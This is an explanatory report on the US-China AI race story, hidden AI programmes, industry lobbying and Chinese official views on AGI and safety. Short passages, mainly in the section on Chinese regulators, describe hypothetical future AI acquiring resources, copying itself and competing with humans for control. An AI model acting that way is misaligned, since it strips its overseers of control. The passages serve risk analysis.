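# The US-China AI Race Story and Speculation About Secret AI Programmes

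## What is meant by an AI race and by a secret AI programme?

The United States and China build nearly all of the world's most capable artificial intelligence. American officials and company heads often call the competition between the two countries a race, and some of them say that China runs, or soon will run, a secret AI programme like the Manhattan Project, the wartime effort that produced the first atomic bombs. Chinese officials say less about AI and use different terms, while Chinese observers have their own suspicions about what American laboratories and agencies keep secret. In this report, "race framing" means describing AI development in the two countries as a contest with a finish line and one winner.

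### The basic terms and the main developers

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that does most intellectual work at least as well as people do, though definitions vary widely. In the Brookings podcast *Are the US and China really in an AI “race”?* (2026), R. David Edelman, who handled cyber diplomacy in the Obama White House, said that one could argue some form of AGI already exists, and that nobody will be notified on the day it arrives. The usual Chinese term for AGI can also mean "general-purpose AI", a much more modest idea.

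Superintelligence is AI far more capable than the best humans in nearly every field. Since September 2026 the term has had a second meaning in Washington. *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) describes an order by President Trump that requires federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" where they used to write AI. The order keeps the existing legal definition of AI, which covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for goals that people set. An American official who speaks of leading the world in Super Intelligence may therefore be talking about ordinary software, such as a spam filter.

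A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time, so which models qualify changes as the technology advances. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) and the glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) both define frontier AI by capability, and the former explicitly sets no fixed threshold for a model's size or the computing used to build it.

The computing power that developers use to train and run AI is called compute, and in practice it comes mostly from specialised chips. It is scarce, and a company can have an excellent model but too little compute to meet demand for it. Krywko (2026), in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*, reported that the Chinese developer Moonshot AI unveiled its Kimi K3 model on 17 July 2026 and stopped taking new subscriptions three days later because demand had exceeded its capacity. Compute also needs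 a great deal of electricity. Edelman noted that people now compare data centres more by the power they draw, in megawatts, than by their number of chips.

The developer of an open-weight model publishes its parameters, the numbers it learned in training, so that anyone can download, run and inspect them. Users can reach a closed model only through its owner's service. Lambert's *Open Language Models* (2026) distinguishes open weights from open source, which also includes the training data and code. Few developers release all of these. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found none that included the full data recipe. Outsiders can therefore test what a downloaded Chinese model does without knowing which chips or data were used to train it.

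As of December 2026, the main American developers are Anthropic (Claude), OpenAI (GPT) and Google (Gemini), followed by Meta, Amazon and SpaceX, whose AI division makes Grok. The main Chinese developers are Alibaba (Qwen), DeepSeek, Moonshot AI (Kimi), Zhipu (GLM) and ByteDance (Doubao). MiniMax and Tencent are also active, and Huawei matters mainly for its chips. Most of the leading American models are closed, while most of the leading Chinese ones have open weights.

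### Four contests under one name

People use "the AI race" for at least four contests: to reach AGI first, to sell the best models, to put AI to the widest use, and to apply it in war and intelligence work. Whether the US or China is ahead depends on the contest.

Only the race to AGI has a supposed finish line. According to RAND's *Running the Right Artificial Intelligence Race* (2025), American national security circles believe that the first country to produce AGI will win, and that this will happen within a few years. This belief rests on the idea of a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that its holder could dominate all rivals. Critics doubt that the finish line exists. An article in Lawfare points out that AI has no endpoint comparable to planting a flag on the Moon in the space race. Axios' *AI's global race in the dark* observed in July 2025 that experts could not agree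 on how to tell which of two models is smarter.

Edelman says the American laboratories lead this contest by three, six or eighteen months, depending on whom one asks. It is less clear whether China is competing in it at all. On the same podcast, Kyle Chan, who studies Chinese technology at Brookings, a Washington think tank, described China as "AI-pilled but not AGI-pilled", meaning that it is convinced AI will transform the economy but is not much concerned with a single threshold. By November, however, the blogger jacquesthibs (2026), in *Trump on superintelligence*, had the impression that Chinese companies had come to take AGI seriously, though not superintelligence. A lead towards AGI also does not carry over to physical machines. Chan expects robotics to progress faster in China, which has the largest supply chain for robot parts and more factories to test robots in.

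The commercial contest is easier to measure, because it produces sales figures and test results. The United States has the strongest models on sale. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, put Anthropic's annualised revenue above $65 billion, but judged that Zhipu's GLM 5.3 and Moonshot's Kimi K3 can do many of the coding and agent tasks that earned it. China leads among models that anyone can download. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how long open-weight models took to reach scores that closed ones had already achieved. On 3 December 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind and Amazon's open-weight Ergo was 177 days behind.

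Adoption, or diffusion, is the spread of AI through industry, government and daily life. In March 2026 Chan reported in Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* that Chinese models had overtaken American ones in cumulative downloads on platforms such as Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. He expected the same Chinese companies to keep lagging in compute, which would hold them back in any contest that depends on ever larger models. Downloads measure only part of adoption, because they leave out people who use Claude or GPT through a website. Chan also thinks American firms have the advantage in selling software to businesses.

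Military uses of AI include intelligence analysis, hacking, drones and planning operations. An army has to buy a model, test it and fit it into its routines, so the country with the best laboratory may still have the slower army. *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think* argues that the United States has a narrow lead towards AGI but is in a far more precarious position in bringing AI into its national security organisations. A country may also lead in one military use and trail in another. Chan wants the United States to keep a lead in cyber capabilities and worries about China being first to have a model as good at hacking as Anthropic's Mythos, but the Chinese factories that make civilian drones and robots could presumably supply an army too. The evidence on military use is weaker than the commercial evidence because armed forces do not post their results on leaderboards.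 *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* acknowledges that military applications are important but does not cover them.

Arguments about the race often go wrong by using evidence from one contest to draw conclusions about another. It is a mistake, for example, to treat a hundred thousand downloads of Qwen as a sign that Alibaba is near AGI, or to infer from a San Francisco lab's record benchmark score that soldiers have a working system.

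### The original Manhattan Project

The Manhattan Project was the American programme, with British and Canadian help, that built the first atomic bombs. According to Gosling (2010), in *The Manhattan Project*, it grew out of research that President Roosevelt approved in 1939 for fear that Hitler might get such a weapon first, and became a full-scale effort under the Army Corps of Engineers in 1942. Fehner and Gosling (2012), in *The Manhattan Project*, put its peak workforce at 130,000 and its spending by the end of the war at $2.2 billion, roughly $30 billion in today's money. Its commander, General Leslie Groves, placed the plants at remote sites in Tennessee and Washington state, and the bomb laboratory was at Los Alamos, New Mexico. Most Americans learned of the project only after the bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August 1945. According to FAS's *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More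 Than 1,500 “Leaks”* (2014), officials kept it secret by strictly limiting what each worker knew, hiding budgets, using cover stories for the sites and telling Congress very little. Investigators still handled more than 1,500 leaks, most of them apparently careless talk. Germany and Japan picked up only rumours, but the Soviet Union learned much more. *Espionage and the Manhattan Project*, a US Energy Department history published by OSTI, dates the first Soviet report of Anglo-American bomb discussions to September 1941, almost a year before the Army set up its project, and describes how the physicists Klaus Fuchs and Theodore Hall later passed on weapon designs from Los Alamos. They and other spies probably brought the Soviet bomb forward by at least 12 to 18 months. American officials did not realise how badly their security had failed. Aftergood (2014), in *“Ingenuity” Could Not Prevent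 Atom Bomb Espionage*, found that the project's internal history, written in 1944, recorded the belief that prompt action had prevented any substantial loss.

People who speak of "a Manhattan Project for AI" may mean its funding, urgency, state control or secrecy, and a project can have some of these without the others. For example, by Chan's count, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft announced $650 billion of AI spending for 2026, about twenty times the Manhattan Project's inflation-adjusted cost, and they told their shareholders about it. When someone reports such a project, readers can ask which of these similarities the person can support.

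### Four kinds of hidden programme

A secret AI programme is one whose owners hide its existence, scale, capability or purpose from the public and rivals. Four quite different kinds of programme fit this definition.

A project whose existence is secret is the closest to the wartime case. A government would gather chips, power and researchers at unacknowledged sites and train models that no outsider has heard of. This is what most people picture when they hear "secret AI programme", and it demands the most concealment, because the government cannot explain the buildings, the electricity use or the missing staff.

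Known laboratories with unreleased models are far more common. Outsiders know that Anthropic and DeepSeek exist, for example, but not what their best internal models can do. Companies test models before releasing them, so the strongest model at any moment is probably one the public cannot use. Rankings like Mozilla's and Raschka's compare models that outsiders can test. If one country's laboratories hold models back for longer than the other's, the true gap will differ from the published one, and outsiders cannot tell by how much.

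A military may also use a publicly known commercial model for secret purposes. This is easy with open-weight models such as Qwen or Kimi, which an army can download and run on an isolated network without telling the developer. Using a closed model normally requires the company's cooperation, which leaves contracts, invoices and employees who know about the arrangement.

The remaining possibility is a secret effort to make chips. American export controls limit the advanced chips that China can buy, and estimates of what Chinese laboratories can do depend heavily on estimates of how many chips they have. China's general aim is public. Chan describes an attempt to reproduce almost the entire global chip industry at home, from design software to chemicals, including a way around the extreme ultraviolet machines that only the Netherlands can now produce. A government could still hide how far the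 work has come.

Each kind would leave its own traces.

| What the owner hides | What would reveal it |
|---|---|
| A project's existence | Large sites and power supplies with no declared user, leading researchers who drop out of sight, defectors, leaked documents |
| A known laboratory's unreleased models | Accounts from staff, the company's own safety reports, research results beyond any released model |
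| Military use of a commercial model | Procurement notices, contracts, court records, captured equipment |
| A chip-making effort | Chips in finished products that no known factory could have made, orders for specialised machines and chemicals, recruitment of foreign engineers |

A single clue can fit several of these, or none. DeepSeek's V3.2 model came close to OpenAI's GPT-5 and Google's Gemini 3 on difficult reasoning tasks, although the company probably had far less compute. Chan attributes this to more efficient design, which the Chinese laboratories document in technical reports, and in part to distillation, the training of one model on the outputs of another. Anthropic has accused three Chinese laboratories, including DeepSeek, of distilling its models on a large scale. There is evidence for these explanations, but a surprising score alone is not enough to distinguish them from a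 secret data centre, and someone already inclined to suspect a hidden store of chips could take it as confirmation.

### The information gap

The information gap is the difference between what one side does and what the other side can learn about it. It is narrow for an open-weight model, which an American researcher can examine within hours of its release, wider for a company's internal models, and widest for military work. The side keeping a secret may also not know how much the other side has learned, just as Groves's security officers on the Manhattan Project did not know what Moscow knew.

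Missing information can be a clue. In 1942 a young Soviet physicist, Georgii Flerov, noticed that British and American papers on nuclear fission had suddenly stopped appearing. He correctly inferred that the research had become secret, and wrote to warn Stalin. This was good evidence because scientists in two countries who had been publishing freely all stopped at once on one subject. When an institution has never published much, its silence is weak evidence, because it would publish little whether or not it had anything to hide. The Allies also had little information about Germany's bomb effort, and they feared it until 1944, though it had made almost no progress.

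Claims about secret AI programmes draw on both observed changes and gaps in information, and speakers seldom say which they are using. It is therefore often unclear how much of the fear rests on evidence and how much on a lack of it.

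## How did the race story take hold in Washington, and what has it been used for?

American talk of an AI race with China dates from 2017, when China's cabinet, the State Council, published a New Generation AI Development Plan that aimed to make China a world leader in AI by 2030. American defence and technology circles noticed at once. In a sponsored article in The Atlantic, the defence contractor Booz Allen and the Washington think tank CSIS described a contest at least as consequential as the space race. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, the companion article to an academic study, covers the American side of the story from then on.

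### From a Chinese plan to American chip controls

Companies soon used the argument against regulation. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, testified to the Senate after the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a political consultancy obtained the data of millions of users. He warned that restricting American work in areas such as facial recognition would leave the country behind Chinese competitors. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, holds that since the mid-2010s people with industry interests have used the idea of an AI arms race mainly to oppose regulation.

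In 2019 Defense Secretary Mark Esper warned of China's ambitions and asked technology companies to work with the military on AI. The Pentagon's budget request for AI rose from roughly $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024.

Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, chaired by Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google. Many of its members came from the technology industry. In 2021 the commission warned that America's technological predominance, which it called the backbone of the country's economic and military power, was "under threat". *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) quotes this warning as a sign of growing alarm. The commission asked for more federal research money, a fivefold rise in Pentagon spending on AI, closer ties between the armed forces and commercial developers, and tighter export controls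 on chipmaking equipment.

The Biden administration imposed such controls in October 2022, restricting China's access to advanced chips and the machines that make them. Until then the United States had mostly restricted sales to particular Chinese firms. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) calls the new rules a decisive shift because they targeted the compute behind frontier models in general. According to Transformer, Wired traced the key work to a few people whose careers had overlapped at CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, and at the White House science office. One of them, Jason Matheny, had also worked at Schmidt's commission.

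The idea of a race to AGI became prominent somewhat later. OpenAI released ChatGPT a month after the chip controls, and according to Transformer, some senior officials then began to expect AGI to arrive soon and suddenly and to bring a decisive strategic advantage. In 2024 a congressional commission on China recommended a Manhattan Project-like programme to reach AGI, and the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner published a widely read essay with a similar message. *The Manhattan Trap*, a critique of such plans written in January 2025, found that this view had not yet significantly influenced American military or industrial policy. Most of Washington still wanted a general technological lead over China. Transformer's account, which says that concern about AGI partly drove the containment of China, may therefore overstate AGI's role in the early decisions.

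### A new meaning of winning

President Trump continued to treat AI as a race with China when he returned to office in January 2025, but he changed what winning meant. On his first day he revoked Biden's executive order on AI. DeepSeek released its R1 model the same day, and David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, said R1 showed that Trump was right to revoke the order, because Biden had used it to hamper American companies without considering whether China would do the same to its own.

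The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 opens by saying that the United States is in a race for global dominance in AI. It proposes removing regulatory barriers, discouraging state AI laws, building data centres and power supplies faster, and buying more AI for the government, especially the Pentagon.

Several of the officials behind this policy did not expect AGI soon. Sriram Krishnan, another White House adviser, called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction". If AGI is not imminent, there is less reason to deny China chips and more reason to sell American products everywhere. Sacks defines winning as the world running on American chips, software and models, and he would rather Chinese AI depend on American chips than have China learn to make its own. Nvidia, which would sell those chips, also calls export controls misguided. Phenomenal World (2025) explains the change commercially,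 arguing that American technology companies had earned what they could from the controls and wanted customers abroad.

DeepSeek became evidence for both supporters and opponents of American chip controls. It trained its V3 and R1 models on the H800, which Nvidia had made for the Chinese market to comply with the limits of the time. Supporters can say that the limits were too loose to stop a strong competitor from emerging, while opponents can say that Chinese engineers learned to do more with less because chips were scarce. Phenomenal World judges that the controls were at least as likely to have spurred Chinese innovation as to have contained it.

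By September 2026 some of the story's best-known promoters wanted AI development to slow down. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said that the industry should slow down to let safety measures catch up, and Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman publicly agreed. A day later, Trump conceded that some guardrails were possible but blamed "negative forces" for the warnings and said that "whoever wins AI wins" (*Trump downplays AI curbs as US races China for tech lead*, 2026). Garekar (2026), in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, notes that the company heads wanted a coordinated slowdown and that Trump's allies dismissed their concerns as overblown or self-serving. Xi Jinping visited the White House later that month. In early October, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026), Trump turned down calls for joint safety work with China and instead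 announced a voluntary accord with the leaders of six American technology companies.

### The uses of the story

*When the Chips Are Down*, a study dated 28 April 2026, traces how technology companies and investors used the race with China to promote export controls, military partnerships and lighter regulation. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher on AI risk, wrote it with Yi-Ling Lu, Coleman Snell and Shakeel Hashim. Lu's article for Transformer, which is based on the study, takes its examples from newspaper advertisements, congressional testimony, lobbying websites and company submissions to the government, and adds interviews with specialists on China. The people it quotes agree about the race but disagree about what to do.

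| Speaker | Argument about China | Policy it supported |
|---|---|---|
| Palantir and Scale AI, which sell AI services to the military | The country that brings AI into warfare fastest will win | More Pentagon spending on AI |
| Anthropic | China could overtake the US economically and militarily if it built powerful AI first | Tighter chip exports |
| Nvidia | America wins by sharing its technology with the world | Looser chip exports |
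| Andreessen Horowitz, an investment firm | California's SB 1047 would let China take the lead | Defeat of the bill |
| American Edge Project, an advocacy group that Meta funds | A patchwork of state laws would help China surge ahead | Fewer state AI laws |
| OpenAI | American AI must prevail over authoritarian Chinese AI | Faster data-centre construction, more government use of AI, looser copyright rules |

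Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website that urged Californians to write to their representatives against SB 1047, a 2024 bill that would have required companies to test their most powerful models for safety before release. OpenAI applied the argument most broadly. Altman cited China when seeking government money as early as 2017. In its 2025 submission on the AI Action Plan, the company mentioned China more than thirty times and in every policy proposal, including one to let developers train models on copyrighted work.

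Some of these speakers had a direct stake. Palantir won military contracts worth up to $10 billion during the period, and Scale AI won one worth $249 million in 2022. The day after Trump's inauguration, Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, took out a full-page advertisement in The Washington Post to tell the president that America must win "the AI War". The companies' use of the argument does not prove that it persuaded anyone, since Palantir might have won its contracts on the quality of its software.

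Transformer has interests here too. Hashim, who co-wrote the study, edits Transformer, so the publication was reporting on its own editor's research. Its main funder is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, a foundation concerned with catastrophic risks, including those from AI. The foundation also funds the centre where Lu is a resident journalist. Such a funder has reason to dislike an argument that companies use against safety rules. But the article discloses the funding and also criticises people close to the funder. It lists Open Philanthropy as a backer of CSET and RAND, two of the institutions it says shaped Biden's chip policy, and mentions the foundation's close links with Anthropic.

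### Paid messages about China

The industry also took the story to voters. In August 2025 OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and Andreessen Horowitz launched Leading the Future, a network of super PACs (political committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums independently of candidates). Fortune (2025) reported that the network promised at its launch to oppose policies that "enable China to gain global AI superiority". It later set up a nonprofit, Build American AI, to campaign for federal rather than state rules. By August 2026 the nonprofit had about $50 million, according to Axios' *AI advocacy group launches data center push in battleground states* (2026).

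In May 2026 Wired published an investigation by Taylor Lorenz into how Build American AI used social media. IBTimes UK's *Influencers Reportedly Being Paid to Frame Chinese AI as a Threat* describes two stages of the campaign. Influencers first praised American AI in posts about family routines or productivity. Some labelled these posts as advertising but did not always make clear who had paid. Marketing agencies then offered creators thousands of dollars per video to say that Chinese progress threatened American jobs, personal data and national security. The suggested scripts had them say this while cooking or looking after children. Some creators took the money, and others refused because they disliked the emphasis on China.

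A later investigation supports part of this account. Model Republic's *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?* traced tracking links in posts on X and found that companies or advocacy groups had likely paid more than 80 influencers to promote articles on AI. One post, labelled as an advertisement, named Build American AI. Other posts promoted an article that presented the sale of Nvidia's H200 chips to China as a way to ensure "American AI dominance". Paid posts thus used the race story both to warn readers that Chinese AI threatened their families and to support selling chips to China.

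Chinese state media then made use of Wired's findings. People's Daily Online's *From dark money campaigns to official narratives* (2026) retold them under a headline about how the United States "hypes" a Chinese AI threat. In America, technology investors accused China of paying local activists to oppose data centres. WNYC's *The theory taking the rich by storm* reported that this theory spread despite a lack of evidence.

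China was less prominent in election advertising than these campaigns suggest. Koltai (2026), in *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs*, examined more than 300 online video campaigns for the November midterms and found that the industry's advertisements often did not mention AI. Leading the Future paid for one that praised a Utah Democrat for fighting Trump's movement and another that called a Texas Republican, Chris Gober, a "MAGA warrior". The super PACs of Public First Action, a rival group that favours safety rules and has received $40 million from Anthropic, also adapted their messages to each party's voters. The Texas Tribune (2026) described an earlier advertisement that presented Gober as a supporter of technology investment to "defeat China", also without mentioning AI. The strategists apparently thought that the AI race would persuade officials more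 than voters.

### The case for race framing

Amodei has made one of the fullest arguments for seeking a lead. His 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* proposed an "entente" of democracies that would scale up AI quickly and keep key chips from their rivals. They would share the economic benefits with authoritarian countries that liberalised, while those that refused would face a much stronger, AI-equipped military. The argument depends on three assumptions: that powerful AI will bring military power, that chip controls can preserve a lead, and that democracies would use the advantage better than the Chinese government would. Critics most often attack the third. The AI Now Institute has called it nationalist to presume that American AI would embody better values.

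The military concern does not depend on AGI. Mark Kennedy, who directs the Wahba Institute for Strategic Competition, argued in a 2025 speech that Chinese law makes companies share sensitive information with the state and hide that they have done so. He also argued that China's policy of joining civilian and military technology is feeding an AI-powered arms build-up. In *AI Diplomacy in a Divided World* (2025), he concluded that America was right to restrict chips. The historian Hal Brands goes further in a recent collection of essays on AI and geopolitics, writing that "the bedrock of stability in the AGI era is US advantage" (quoted by Alnajar).

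Defenders can also argue that China might commit itself to an AGI race later, even though it has not done so yet. Export controls work slowly, because a country that already owns a large stock of chips can keep using them for years. A government that waited for proof of a Chinese crash programme might then act too late.

Many people who tell the race story profit from it, which is a reason to check their claims but does not refute them. In the debate over chip exports, for example, Nvidia gains from selling to China, and Anthropic may gain if its Chinese competitors have less compute. Since both sides have a commercial motive, motive alone cannot show whether looser or tighter exports are the better policy. There is also some evidence that officials believed what they said. Axios' reporters wrote in January 2025 that every background conversation with President Biden's senior team "came back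 to China". Officials who spoke that way in private were probably not just repeating a public slogan.

A more serious objection accepts that the stakes are high. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) agree that AGI may be near and that superintelligence could give one state dominance. They conclude that this is why racing is dangerous: the United States might lose, fear of a shifting balance of power might lead to war, and developers in a hurry might lose control of the AI. Alnajar reports some evidence against the second danger. The political scientist Jacquelyn Schneider, drawing on experiments and war games, found fear much less likely than anger or overconfidence to make people strike first. Her finding doesn't affect the danger of losing control of the AI, which doesn't depend on how leaders behave in a crisis.

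### Is the race an American construction?

Ó hÉigeartaigh argued in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025) that the story of a US-China race for dominance "began as, and in significant regards remains to date, a fiction". *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) reproduces a long passage in which he reasons that a race needs at least two competitors who are trying to win, while the stronger versions of the story come almost entirely from the West. He sees the existing race to AGI as mainly one among American companies. He also fears that the fiction could become self-fulfilling.

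Ó hÉigeartaigh's concern long predates the recent lobbying. In 2018 he and Cave warned in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* that talk of a race could make conflict more likely and lead developers to neglect safety. They also acknowledged that the talk reflected real shifts in strategy, including China's announcement of ambitious goals for global leadership.

That acknowledgement limits the claim that the race story is an American construction. Chinese leaders set the 2030 goal without prompting from Silicon Valley. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) recounts that in October 2018 Xi Jinping told a Communist Party study session that China should occupy "the high ground in critical and core AI technologies", which plainly describes a competition. People outside the industry also helped create the American story. In a review of writing on an "AI cold war", He and Heeks found that government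 officials and policy commentators largely shaped the idea because they saw AI as a matter of national security, although critics say it serves technology firms and defence contractors.

The claim is much stronger when it concerns AGI. Rendall and colleagues, who take superintelligence seriously, do not think China yet appears bent on racing towards it. China's main plan for spreading AI through its economy does not mention AGI, and Transformer reports no concerted government attempt to pool the country's compute, which a large state AGI project would need. Both governments compete for technological leadership, but present evidence suggests that the idea of a race to AGI is mainly American. Ó hÉigeartaigh limits the claim to the "stronger forms" of the story, which is more careful than simply calling the AI race a fiction.

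American talk of a race has had some effect in China. Samm Sacks, who studies Chinese technology policy at the think tank New America, was at an AI conference in Shanghai when the AI Action Plan came out. A Chinese participant there said the plan's opening line made things very hard for people in China arguing for safety guardrails. This is a single anecdote, but it shows how a race that only one side believes in could become real.

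### Did the story change decisions?

A politician can cite China to justify a decision already made for other reasons, so citing it is weak evidence that the argument influenced the decision. The evidence is stronger when officials give something up because of the argument, repeat it in private, or change their plans after hearing it.

The chip controls pass some of these tests. They cost American companies sales, they were aimed at China specifically, and the officials responsible kept bringing up China in private. They are hard to explain without a real fear of Chinese AI. The controls have since been loosened under a president who talks about the race even more, which suggests that the story does not determine policy.

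The race story has a mixed record in disputes over regulation. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024, as Andreessen Horowitz had wanted, but Newsom's stated objection was that the bill regulated models by size and cost instead of by how risky their use was. Companies and their allies also wanted a federal moratorium on state AI laws. A lobbyist quoted by Lawfare said that a "fractured, state-by-state system" would slow America in its race with China, and advertisements warned against letting China "get the upper hand". The Senate nonetheless voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to remove such a moratorium from a budget bill.

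The clearest case is an executive order that Trump was due to sign on 21 May 2026. Anthropic's Mythos model had shown that AI could find security flaws in much of the world's software, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had called in the heads of Wall Street banks to warn them. Under the order, agencies were to strengthen their own defences and set up a voluntary process for the government to examine powerful models before release. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) describes a leaked draft that set a 90-day review period and expressly ruled out any mandatory licence.

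Trump called off the ceremony about three hours before it was due to start. He told reporters, "We're leading China, we're leading everybody," and said he did not want to get in the way of that lead (Binkley and O'Brien, 2026, *Trump says he's calling off widely anticipated order to rein in AI*). According to Frazier and Rozenshtein, Sacks, who had already left the White House, phoned Trump that morning. Sacks reportedly passed on the industry's worry that a voluntary review could become a licensing system in practice, slow American development and hand China the lead. PYMNTS relayed reports in Semafor and The Washington Post that also named Musk and Zuckerberg.

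Judging by the sequence of events, the China argument appears to have changed the decision, but there are other explanations. One of Frazier and Rozenshtein's sources said that Trump "just hates regulation". Sources told Nextgov (*White House postpones signing of AI executive order*, 2026) that several company heads could not attend, although others were already on their way to Washington. The administration was also divided. Bessent wanted the order signed, and Vice President JD Vance had said two days earlier that the president wanted both to win the race and to protect people.

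Trump signed a version of the order on 2 June, twelve days later. *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance* (Cameron, 2026) reports that it asks companies to give the government up to 30 days to assess frontier models before release. So the argument about China did not stop government review. It may have helped cut the review period from 90 days to 30. Someone worried about losing a race would have asked for roughly that, but a president who simply disliked regulation could have wanted the same cut.

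## What do Chinese leaders, companies and scholars say about AGI and about a race?

In the American race story, China is trying to reach AGI first. The Chinese government has not publicly set that goal. Its plans are mostly about using AI throughout the economy, but official writers have also begun to warn that very advanced AI could escape human control. Several Chinese companies do say that they want to build AGI.

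Some of these statements carry more weight than others. Ministries and provinces have to act on national plans, so the plans are the best public evidence of policy. Xi Jinping's speeches matter almost as much, because officials quote and apply them. A minister's essay reflects the concerns of that ministry, and an article in a Party journal may announce a policy, test an idea or express only its author's view. Company heads are often talking to investors. Scholars can disagree more freely, but their views do not bind the government.

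### Plans and speeches

The State Council's AI+ Initiative of 2025, China's most comprehensive plan for AI, mentions neither AGI nor superintelligence. Its most urgent aims are to strengthen the economy and cope with demographic change. According to Transformer, it resembles the Internet+ plan of 2015, which promoted the use of the internet in one industry after another. In the People's Daily, the Party's newspaper, the government's economic planners compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet. Countries gained from those inventions by using them widely, and no single moment decided a winner.

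The 15th Five-Year Plan, published in March 2026, goes slightly further. In it, the government says it will "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence". Transformer takes the cautious wording as a sign that the government has not committed itself to any one approach. The phrase includes no date and no claim that China must reach AGI first. Still, ministries and provinces that want to fund AGI research can now cite the national plan.

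Party magazines have discouraged readers from thinking of AI as a mind. In *人工智能越强，我们越需要什么* ("The stronger AI becomes, the more we need what?"), published in the Party theory magazine Red Flag Manuscript, Yang Jianlei (2026) describes AI as a new tool of production and argues that people want technology that extends human abilities, not a separate intelligence. Yang warns that treating AI as a mysterious "digital life" could lead to strategic misjudgements. The article is still competitive in outlook, as Yang complains that China has grown used to following Western ideas and asks how it can move from following to leading.

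In a speech at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai in July 2026, Xi compared AI to a legendary horse that can cover a thousand li in a day, and said that it should run both fast and steadily. *让人工智能这匹千里马既跑得快又跑得稳* (2026), a commentary on the website of Qiushi, the Party's main theory journal, takes its title from this line. It argues that AI development will stagnate without speed and be reckless without stability. It describes a competition with no finish line, in which a country must master core technologies to gain the initiative in the new industrial revolution.

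In the same speech Xi said that AI should "always remain under human control". Chinese regulators had been writing about the danger of losing that control for two years. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) traces the concern to a safety framework that the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, oversaw in September 2024. Its drafters could not rule out that future AI might acquire resources, copy itself, become self-aware and compete with humans for control. In an expanded version a year later, the regulator added that such behaviour might follow a sudden, unexpectedly large leap in intelligence. Chinese officials had therefore addressed runaway AI in regulatory guidance while leaving AGI out of the AI+ Initiative.

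### Words that change in translation

The usual Chinese term for AGI is 通用人工智能. The first two characters mean "general" in the sense of suited to many uses, and the last four mean "artificial intelligence". An English translator can therefore write either "artificial general intelligence" or "general-purpose AI". Even a chatbot that can translate and write code may count as general-purpose AI.

Chinese authors use the term 通用人工智能 both for existing technology and for something still anticipated. Su and Jia (2025), in *跨越核技术类比陷阱* ("Getting past the trap of the nuclear analogy"), clearly mean existing technology when they refer to breakthroughs in 通用人工智能 technology "represented by large language models". Peng and Zeng (2026), in *为何全球关注超级人工智能* ("Why the world is paying attention to superintelligence"), published in the People's Daily, use the term for something people eagerly look forward to,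 and contrast it with superintelligence. The phrase in the Five-Year Plan is too short to show which sense its drafters meant, and readers who see only the English "AGI" won't know that the Chinese term is ambiguous.

The Chinese word used for AI safety, 安全, is also broad, covering both safety and security, including the security of the political system. Official standards that took effect in November 2025 require developers to test a model with at least 2,000 questions covering 31 risks, according to China Media Project, which studies how the Party manages information. Violations of "core socialist values", such as undermining national unity, are at the top of the list. When the project's researchers asked models from DeepSeek and Zhipu about Uyghur cultural exchange programmes, both produced only statements that the government was protecting the culture of all ethnic groups.

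China Media Project used these findings to dispute the view of Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, that Chinese and Western ideas of AI safety were drawing closer. It noted that ten of the seventeen Chinese companies that signed a safety pledge in December 2024 had contributed to the standards. This is a good reason not to assume that a Chinese promise of "AI safety" is about catastrophic accidents. But the internet regulator's passage on AI that copies itself and seeks power can hardly be about censorship. The Chinese state worries about both catastrophic accidents and content it wants to censor, so readers have to check which dangers a text lists.

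### The security minister and the Party journal

On 13 September 2026 State Security Minister Chen Yixin, who heads China's main civilian intelligence agency, published an essay on the dangers of AI. *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development* (Rao, 2026) reports that Chen listed six main risks, including one to the security of the political regime. The Straits Times column *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (2026) says he was most concerned about social stability, which deepfakes, influence operations and large-scale "cognitive warfare" could damage, and then about cyberthreats that would make it easier to collect sensitive information. The essay does not mention human extinction, although American researchers had been warning of it all week.

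Chen also wrote that two American products, Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber, could pose serious risks to the systems that China's critical infrastructure depends on.

The News International's *China's spy chief reveals growing fears over AI's impact* (2026) presented the essay as a warning of an immediate threat to the Party's hold on power, while the Reuters report in The Straits Times concentrated on the American models. Chen's ministry exists to protect Party rule and to counter foreign spies, so its minister would be likely to emphasise both. The essay is therefore weak evidence of what the whole leadership thinks about AGI, but better evidence that a senior official fears American models that already exist. That fear gives China a reason to want equally strong models, whether or not anyone in Beijing believes in superintelligence.

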